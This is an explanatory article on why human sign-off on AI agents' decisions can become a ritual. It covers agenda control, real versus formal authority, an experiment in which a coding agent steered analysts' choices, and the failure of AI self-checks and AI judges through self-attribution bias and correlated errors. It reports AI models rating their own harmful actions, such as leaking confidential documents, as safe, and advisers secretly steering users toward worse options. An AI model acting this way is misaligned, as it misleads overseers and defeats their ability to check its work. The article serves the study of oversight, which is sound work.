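# Closed decision loops: why human approval of AI decisions becomes a ritual

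## What is a closed decision loop, and when does a human approval count as control?

In a closed decision loop, an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies the options, assesses the risks, recommends an action and confirms that the chosen action is safe, while a human only approves it. Such loops can arise wherever organisations let software prepare their decisions, for example in running computer systems, hiring staff, granting credit, awarding social benefits or choosing military targets. Laws and company policies often treat the person who approves as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. Researchers who study human oversight doubt that a person's presence is enough, and several have tried to define what else is needed.

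### Five functions and one signature

A considered decision involves five functions: proposing options, assessing their risks, recommending one, confirming that it is safe, and approving it. A safety confirmation is the statement, test result or report the approver relies on when she accepts that an action is safe enough to go ahead.

Organisations have reason to spread these functions over several people. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) split the decision process into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They wanted to explain why large companies, partnerships and nonprofits survive even though the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences. They argued that these organisations survive because the people who initiate and implement a decision do not also hold exclusive power to ratify and monitor it.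 They allowed an exception for small organisations, where the one or few people with the relevant knowledge can perform all four steps if they also carry the financial risk, which an AI system does not.

Fama and Jensen use "ratification" to mean choosing which proposals to carry out. Here it means, more narrowly, approving a proposal without having shaped the options or checked the evidence independently. A board that sends a plan back and asks for alternatives does more than ratify.

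In an invented example used throughout, a company runs an AI agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as running commands or editing files. Every day the agent proposes 200 changes to the company's computer systems, rates their risk, recommends them and reports that its tests passed. About 1% of the changes, or two a day, would do harm, such as deleting customer records or opening a security hole. A duty engineer signs each change before it takes effect.

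The company could have ended up working this way without ever deciding to. At first its engineers wrote the changes, a colleague rated the risk and a separate team ran the tests. Then the agent began to draft changes. Since it had already processed the code, someone let it rate the risk too, and later rank the proposals. Finally it wrote and ran the tests. Each step saved labour, and because an engineer still signed off on every change, the company's human approval policy never needed amending. But that engineer used to weigh work from three separate human sources, and now she has only the agent's account of its own work and 2.4 minutes to review each change, even if she does nothing else in an eight-hour shift.

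### In, on and out of the loop

Throughout these stages the engineer remains what policy documents call a human in the loop: a person whose approval the system needs before its proposal takes effect. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons, set out the usual three-way division. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the eye of an operator who can override it, and with a human out of the loop it acts without any human input. The duty engineer would be on the loop if the agent applied its own changes while she watched and could halt them, and out of it if nobody watched. (Control engineers mean something else by a "closed loop": a machine that corrects itself by feedback, as a thermostat does, with or without a person.)

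These labels are of little use in judging control. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* that they set no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement, and that which label applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the duty engineer is in the loop if the process is releasing changes, but the agent is alone in the loop if the process is judging whether a change is safe.

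Human Rights Watch had already counted a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision was too limited to matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, applies similar reasoning to civilian decisions. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, no matter who signs off on it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume automation and build their oversight accordingly, though it does not conclude that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker.

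### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a fuller, philosophical account of control. It starts from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many states had endorsed "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it was. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls nothing. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from work on free will and moral responsibility.

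The tracking condition requires a decision-making system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took its form from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. They illustrate this with a man watching a Wimbledon final. While he is out of the room, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. He returns, sees last year's winning point and turns off the set, believing he has seen this year's result. The match then resumes and the same player wins. The man's belief about who won is true and he has good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing had the player lost.

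An engineer who signs everything is in the viewer's position. She is right about 198 changes out of 200, but she would also have signed those 198 if they had been harmful. Tracking requires the approval step to let harmless changes through and stop harmful ones. Let *d* be the chance that the engineer stops a harmful change (her detection rate) and *f* the chance that she stops a harmless one. Her approval tracks harm only if *d* is well above *f*. Suppose she rejects two changes a day at random to look diligent. Then *d* and *f* are both 1%, and she catches one harmful change every fifty days on average. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work by probabilities, and they let the threshold of sufficient reliability depend on the purpose at hand.

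The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognize that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. The company has such a gap if the team that set up the agent knows that its tests never touch the customer database, but the duty engineer, who answers for the changes, assumes that they do.

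Neither condition requires a human to approve each act. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They argue that people can control a system through its design, its limits and the rules for its use, but they doubt that existing military procedures achieve this. A duty engineer may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to control its agent.

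### What the person who signs must have

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the human overseer rather than the whole system. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The duty engineer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Her reject button gives her causal power if a rejected change stays rejected, but it is a pseudo-option if the agent resubmits the change an hour later and the next person on shift approves it.

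The engineer needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the risk. She does not need to know everything. But her position is weakest here, because in a closed loop the agent supplies the description of the change, its risk rating and the test report.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The oversight then becomes ineffective through no fault in the person's character, and someone approving the 170th routine change of the day is in much the same position.

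Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk. An engineer has a conflict of roles if her manager judges her by the number of changes released. Accountability can also create the wrong incentive. If she must file a report for every rejection but not for an approval, she may approve a doubtful change.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. In their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible. An engineer without access to the relevant facts is therefore not morally responsible for failing to stop the harm, even though she approved the decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call it an illusion of control when an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm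 but not the agency.

### Bainbridge's irony

Choosing a competent engineer and giving her better screens may not satisfy all these conditions. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using the control rooms of industrial plants. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. When the rules of a decision are explicit, a computer applies them faster, more exactly and to more variables than a person can, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". She also warned that operators supervise well because they once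 ran the plant by hand, an experience their successors will lack. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help much, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. It cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of a program). Our duty engineer does both whenever she signs based on the agent's summary.

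The irony applies only partly here. Bainbridge's operator had to keep up with a continuous process, whereas a proposed change can usually wait. The engineer may also have information the agent lacks, for instance that the finance department is closing its books tonight. She can in principle check the change, but she needs time and information of her own to do so.

Psychologists have separate names for two ways in which a check like hers lapses. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The engineer shows this bias if the log on her screen records a deletion of customer data and she signs because the agent rated the change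 low-risk. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring the trait, it is present when a person monitors an automated system less often than she should and performance suffers. The engineer has become complacent if, after three quiet months, she no longer opens the log. The two overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both with a single model of attention. The difference still matters in practice because clearer evidence on the screen doesn't help someone who has stopped looking at it. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention caused by many similar requests, so it can set in even when the machine is often wrong.

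### Ritual, delegation and open automation

A company can test any approval step by asking whether it would have stopped a bad proposal. Ritual oversight is a recorded approval step whose outcome hardly depends on whether the proposal is good or bad, meaning that *d* is close to *f*. The company should test the signature separately as well as the whole arrangement. If an automatic rollback undoes most harmful changes within a minute, the company may have a good deal of control while the signature adds nothing.

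Leaving some proposals unread can be sensible delegation rather than ritual. Suppose the engineers find from past incidents that 150 of the 200 daily changes belong to classes that do little damage and that they can reverse within minutes, such as the wording of web pages. They let the agent make those changes alone, and a named person who understands the agent's limits answers for that choice. The duty engineer then has nearly ten minutes for each of the other 50. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) also accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend automating low-risk actions, requiring human confirmation with structured evidence for medium-risk ones, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel. Such sorting is less safe if it relies on the agent's own risk ratings,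 because a harmful change that the agent rates as low-risk then skips review.

The company could also drop the signature, let the agent apply all 200 changes and say so openly. Whether that is reasonable or reckless depends on the possible damage and the other safeguards. A ritual approval stops almost no bad proposals, so dropping it removes almost no protection at that stage, and nobody is misled. Under a ritual, managers and customers rely on a check that does not exist, and the EDPS warns that trust in human reviewers can lead organisations to neglect testing the system itself. A ritual can therefore be worse than no approval at all, which is the strongest argument for abolishing many such approvals rather than repairing them.

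The company can't tell from its approval log which of these arrangements it has. On a day when the agent proposes nothing harmful, a careful engineer and one who reads nothing can both sign the same 200 approvals. To tell them apart, the company has to test the engineer with proposals that someone already knows are bad.

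## Who decides when the AI writes the options and the reasons?

Suppose the company tests its duty engineer by planting harmful changes among the agent's proposals, and she rejects every one. Her approval is then more than a ritual, but she may still have little influence over the company's systems, because the agent picks which changes she sees and she can only approve or reject them.

### A veto over someone else's proposals

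Residents of some American school districts are in much the same position. The school authorities write a budget, and the residents either accept it or fall back on an amount set by law. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled such votes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They call whoever writes the proposal the agenda setter, and the fall-back amount the status quo. They assume that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what the voters prefer.

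Suppose the engineer is the only voter. Of the company's 100 servers, 20 already run a new version of its software. She would like 50 to run it by tomorrow, enough to learn from and few enough to contain a fault. The agent is instructed to finish upgrades, so its goal is to get as close to 100 as it can. If she minds having too many upgraded servers as much as having too few, 80 is as bad for her as staying at 20, because both are 30 away from her ideal. She will accept anything in between. The agent therefore proposes 80, and she signs, since Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. She is no better off than under the status quo, whereas she would have chosen 50 if she had written the proposal herself.

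The agent can reach 80 without knowing the engineer's preferences. It could propose 100, then 90, then 80, and she might reject the first two and approve the third. An auditor would see her reject two proposals out of three. An agent that had learned her limit would propose 80 first, and she would never reject a proposal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so the auditor can learn little from her rejection rate about who is in control.

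The worse the result of refusing, the more the proposer can get approved. For any status quo *q* below 50, the most the engineer will accept is 100 − *q*. If 40 servers are already upgraded, she will accept a total of up to 60, and if none are, she will accept all 100. If 50 or more are already upgraded, she will not approve any more. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, although in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition.

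American legislators were then considering budget rules that would make public programmes justify their spending from zero every few years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because hardly anyone would let a valued programme drop to nothing. Approval rules for AI carry a similar risk. When doing nothing is harmful, a rule that nothing runs until someone signs helps whoever writes the proposals, even though it looks strict.

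In the school districts, the law fixed the fall-back and the voters knew what it was. In a closed loop, the agent also describes what will happen if the engineer refuses. Suppose its report convinces her that leaving the old servers alone tonight is as bad as having upgraded none. She will then accept a proposal to upgrade 100, which leaves her 50 away from her ideal, further than if the agent had proposed nothing. An agent that also selects the evidence about safety can therefore harm her more than the basic model allows.

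The result depends on the proposer's monopoly. An engineer who can reply "make it 50" or turn to another proposer is no longer in this position. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's role would bring the outcome back to what the median voter wants. They also saw an advantage in controlled agendas, which always produce a decision and do so with little effort.

### Formal and real authority

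An engineer who does not know that 50 is the better number gains little from the right to write "50". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. The superior in the model is much freer than a voter in a school referendum. She can choose any project and overrule her subordinate, but she may not know enough to do so.

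At first, the projects look identical to both of them, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one blindly. Each can put in effort to learn what every project is worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite regardless of his advice. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because on average it benefits her and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they choose no project. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

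His favourite option may not be hers, so Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of her best possible benefit that she can expect from it. A higher α means closer interests. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α of that best benefit. The table keeps *e* at 0.9 and α at 0.7 while her knowledge, *E*, falls.

| Chance that the superior is informed (*E*) | Subordinate decides | Nothing happens | Superior's expected benefit, as a share of the best possible |
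|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 2% | 93% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 67% |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 63% |

Her formal authority is the same in every row. An engineer with 2.4 minutes per change is probably near the bottom of the table, with the agent as the subordinate.

The superior can get there without being lazy. In the model, she keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*) times her stake in the decision. The better informed her adviser is and the closer his interests are to hers, the less reason she has to look. Overload also reduces her checking, because attending to one subordinate makes it harder to attend to the others. Urgency has the same effect. If a product will soon be out of date, every day of checking costs sales, so she makes only a cursory investigation or none. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only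 when the annual report arrives, by which time they can usually do nothing but approve it.

They also found a benefit in this loss of control. A subordinate works harder to find good projects when he expects his boss to overrule him less often, so a company can gain by keeping its managers overloaded. This argument presumably applies poorly to AI agents, whose effort does not depend on how often they expect to be overruled, so a company that overloads its duty engineer would lose control without getting more effort from the agents.

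Even an uninformed superior has some power. If she knows that one kind of project would be disastrous, she can refuse to sign until her subordinate rules it out. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify immediately and without effort, while soft information is only a suggestion. The agent's assurance that a change deletes no customer records is close to hard information if the engineer can rerun the check in a second, but soft if she has to take the agent's word for it.

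### Fifty analysts and a coin

In these models everyone knows whose proposal they have adopted, but people who work with an AI agent for an hour may not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts its post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) from the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, the paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin behind the post, reports a randomised test of that assumption.

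Fifty analysts trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend or end a subsidised advisory service for its members. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), about 40% of members had enrolled, and the board wanted to see a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4% but had not defined productivity. On the way to a recommendation each analyst had to settle four questions that have no single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces them:

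- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments
- whether to assess only the enrolled farms or the full membership
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and so across the board's threshold.

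The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each question, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts did not know this. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, describes hidden instructions that told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

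On the four analytical questions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. That figure is also a rough measure of the agent's real authority. Suppose the agent's preference determined a share *r* of the decisions and the analysts made the rest without regard to it. Half of the rest would match the agent's preference by chance, so *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = 0.86, and *r* is 0.72. The analysts had full formal authority throughout and could have chosen either option.

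Many of them probably had no view for the agent to change. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The results for analysts who had already taken a side are more telling, because 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect of its disagreement at 53 percentage points.

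For the final recommendation, the agent's lean raised the chance that analysts chose its side by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The trial therefore does not establish that the agent could directly persuade analysts to reach a conclusion. But the agent may have influenced them indirectly, through the four earlier questions. In an unplanned analysis, the leans on those questions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

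Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when asked to justify their choices, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The results don't show whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, a manager reading the justifications would find competent reasons but rarely learn where they came from.

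The trial also found better results with the agent, so it isn't a case against using one. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. However, only 11 analysts worked without AI, so the 55% represents six people, and 新智元 says all 11 had chosen to work that way. More careful or more skilled analysts may have preferred the agent. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but how much of it is due to the agent is uncertain.

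The trial has other limits, most of which KIberblick lists. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They used a single task with synthetic data. Their participants knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The agent was also instructed to take a side, which an ordinary assistant is not. But an agent without that instruction still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it was hardly neutral.

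According to IT之家, the effect did not reliably change with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), suggests that expertise does matter. In it, 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less of it so they could break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output. The findings could both hold if expertise helps people notice when something is wrong, because neither option in the Anthropic trial was wrong.

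### What written reasons do

Having the AI explain itself, so that the approver can check its reasoning, can make the approver rely on it more. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, producing 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation without reasons, and some saw it with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators rely on the recommendations more. In the working-paper version, Lane and Boussioux (2025) connect this result to the high mental load of rapid screening, which the duty engineer also faces.

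The effect differed by type of decision. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a conference paper on the experiment by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that AI assistance made screeners reject more proposals, especially on subjective criteria. One of the researchers writes in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that rationales had their strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. The agent in a closed loop mostly recommends approval, so the experiment may overstate how much the agent's reasons would influence the engineer.

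Reasons did help some screeners disagree with the AI. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane 2025), an earlier version of the study, tracked mouse movements to measure how closely screeners engaged with the advice. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, deeper engagement led to more overrides, especially among screeners who were given a rationale. This fits Aghion and Tirole's distinction between hard and soft information. A claim that a screener can check against the application is nearly hard information, and reading it closely raises *E*. A fluent argument about whether an idea is promising is soft, and may increase her confidence without adding to her knowledge.

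It is less clear whether the extra agreement made the decisions worse. The Foster School account says that AI assistance improved screening overall, with or without explanations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a vendor's blog post that appears to describe the same experiment, says that explanations cancelled the improvement. It reports that evaluators passed fewer ideas that experts would reject, but turned down substantially more that experts would have advanced. The Foster School account deserves more weight because it comes from the researcher. If the blog post is right about the pattern, the damage depends on the setting, since a funder may never learn that a rejected idea was good, while an engineer who wrongly rejects a harmless change usually loses an hour.

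### Does it matter which defensible option wins?

A defender of the analysts could say they did nothing wrong. Both options were sound, the agent gave honest reasons, and the work had fewer serious errors. An analyst without an agent would also have picked one option, perhaps out of habit. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this view, because in it an uninformed superior does best by approving what an informed subordinate with reasonably similar interests recommends.

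The reply is largely right for one analyst making one low-stakes choice, but it is weaker for the cooperative. An option that a statistician can defend may still be wrong for the client. Yield per unit of cost is the better measure if members care about income, but yield per hectare may be better if they care about feeding the region. Suppose the service raises one measure by 6% and the other by 1%. The agent's preference for one measure then decides whether the farmers keep the service, and the board never learns that there was a choice, though it could have said what it cared about. Turner, who writes about data analysis, worries about work that looks sound but rests on judgement calls its author barely considered. Human analysts can produce such work too. In both cases, the remedy is to show the board how the result changes under the other option.

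The reply also assumes that the approver can recognise a good adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues that casts doubt on this. Its 233 participants rated options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, which raised the odds of users preferring such an option roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of these advisers' users still called them helpful. The participants were not professionals judging work in their own field, and the experiment does not show that commercial assistants have hidden aims. But it suggests that a user's satisfaction is poor evidence of a high α.

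The problem grows when many teams consult the same model. If ten teams faced the same one of the four analytical questions and each chose independently and at random, at least eight would choose the same answer about 11% of the time. An outsider would usually see the disagreement and infer that the question was open. If all ten instead used one model that leaned toward one answer, and followed it 86% of the time, at least eight would agree with it about 85% of the time. No team would have made an error, but a reader who counted ten separate studies would take the agreement for evidence. Human teams share textbooks and habits, so their choices are less independent than the random case assumes, but a model that picks the same five options in 91% of runs is far more uniform than a profession is likely to be.

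The researchers warn of such a false consensus and fear that it could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews, IT之家 reports. They suggest that agents give the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's view first. A company could also bring in another proposer, creating the competition that Romer and Rosenthal left for later work. That competition depends on the agents having different leanings, which buying from a different vendor does not guarantee. If both agents favour 100 servers and neither gains by undercutting the other, the engineer may get the same offer of 80 twice.

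## What is a safety confirmation worth when the AI gives it about its own work?

Along with the proposal, the duty engineer gets the agent's report that the change passed its tests. How much she should rely on that report depends on how often the agent would also have reported a pass for a harmful change, which she rarely knows.

### What a pass tells the engineer

On an average day 198 of the agent's 200 changes are safe and two are harmful. Suppose its check passes 98% of safe changes and 10% of harmful ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a passed change is harmful:

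(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.10%

The pass has cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. But if the check misses most of what the agent missed when it wrote the change, and so passes 80% of harmful changes instead of 10%, the risk after a pass is about 0.82%. The engineer then learns almost nothing from the report. She can't see the difference between the two checks, because the good one passes about 194 changes a day and the poor one about 196.

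The poor check has a shared blind spot, an error that the proposing system and the checking system both miss for the same reason. A coding agent can easily create one by writing its tests after the code. Suppose the request was to delete accounts inactive for 30 months, and the agent wrote 30 days. If it then takes the expected results from its own code, the test will confirm that accounts disappear after 30 days. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests generated after faulty code detected 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests generated independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that, when shown buggy code, wrote a test that passes only if the program returns "false", although the correct program returns "true". A check that passes 80% of harmful changes is therefore plausible.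 The company can avoid this particular problem by having the tests written from the request, before the code exists.

### Judging its own work

A model that can spot a flaw may still fail to report it in something it has just done. This matters because products such as Claude Code already run automated checks on an agent's actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate an action either when a user presented it in a fresh conversation or as something the model itself had just produced. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

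Khullar and colleagues measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen working code patch above a randomly chosen broken one. That chance was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a fresh conversation and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Self-rating raised the scores of broken patches more than those of working ones, which is especially bad for a safety check. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself.

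The bias depended on the action's place in the conversation, and telling a model outright that it had written the action made little difference. A company can therefore remove much of the bias easily by asking for the rating in a new conversation. But if it tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, the monitor will look better than it is in use.

A fresh conversation does not stop a model from preferring its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. The judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much. Hiding the models' names did not help; the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see them. One reason may be that a model can recognise its own output without a label. *Self-Preference Bias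 in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own, especially on programming tasks.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early studies of this bias did not separate it from answer quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right. The medical study partly answers this objection by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. However, a judge with relevant knowledge the others lacked would also rank its own answer higher, and would be right to do so. The objection is weaker against Khullar and colleagues because their comparison kept both the action and the model the same.

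### A second opinion

The company could ask for a second confirmation, but this helps only if the second checker stops harmful changes that the first one passed. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks with known answers: checking facts, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing programs and spotting popular misconceptions. They estimated how strongly the judgements behind the votes were correlated, from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (the same errors). The median was 1.00 when the same model voted again. The average was about 0.6 for pairs of publicly downloadable models from different families.

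The table applies their statistical model to the engineer's better checker, which passes 10% of harmful changes.

| Second confirmation | Harmful changes that pass both checks | Risk after both passes | A harmful change gets through about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.10% | 5 days |
| Same model (correlation 1.0) | 10% | 0.10% | 5 days |
| Different family (correlation 0.6) | 3.9% | 0.04% | 13 days |
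| Unrelated errors (correlation 0) | 1% | 0.01% | 50 days |

The mean for repeated votes was 0.84, lower than the median, so asking the same model twice is not always useless. These results come from benchmark questions, and checkers of real system changes may be wrong together more or less often.

Even models from competing companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors matter for checking because a model that grades another from its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself.

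*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in nine AI judges that marked free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama 51%. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Their evidence is correlational and the models are now old, but the pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

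Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagree on many of the questions, and "right" meant matching the majority of 100 human annotators, so a panel would probably do better on clear-cut questions. Still, an engineer who reads that nine checkers approved a change is likely to treat that as much stronger evidence than it is.

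Majority voting also discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time. The company could use these minority answers by sending a person every change that any checker rejects, but this would raise more false alarms. If 15 checkers each rejected 2% of safe changes, and their false alarms were unrelated, the engineer would have to clear about 50 safe changes a day. Li and Hai show that the best number of required approvals depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a needless rejection. In their data, choosing the number this way reduced losses more than the further step of modelling shared errors did.

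There is little practical evidence on whether buying a checker from another vendor helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4, from another developer, raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from outside did no better than the original Claude model. The study is small, and raw outputs are missing for the same-model reviews.

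### A test chosen to pass

These failures are all mistakes, but *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a checker can also mislead without making a mistake or lying, even when the reader reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor must report the full result of an investigation but can choose what to investigate. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she would acquit everyone. The investigation that wins the most convictions incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that half of those she convicts are innocent.

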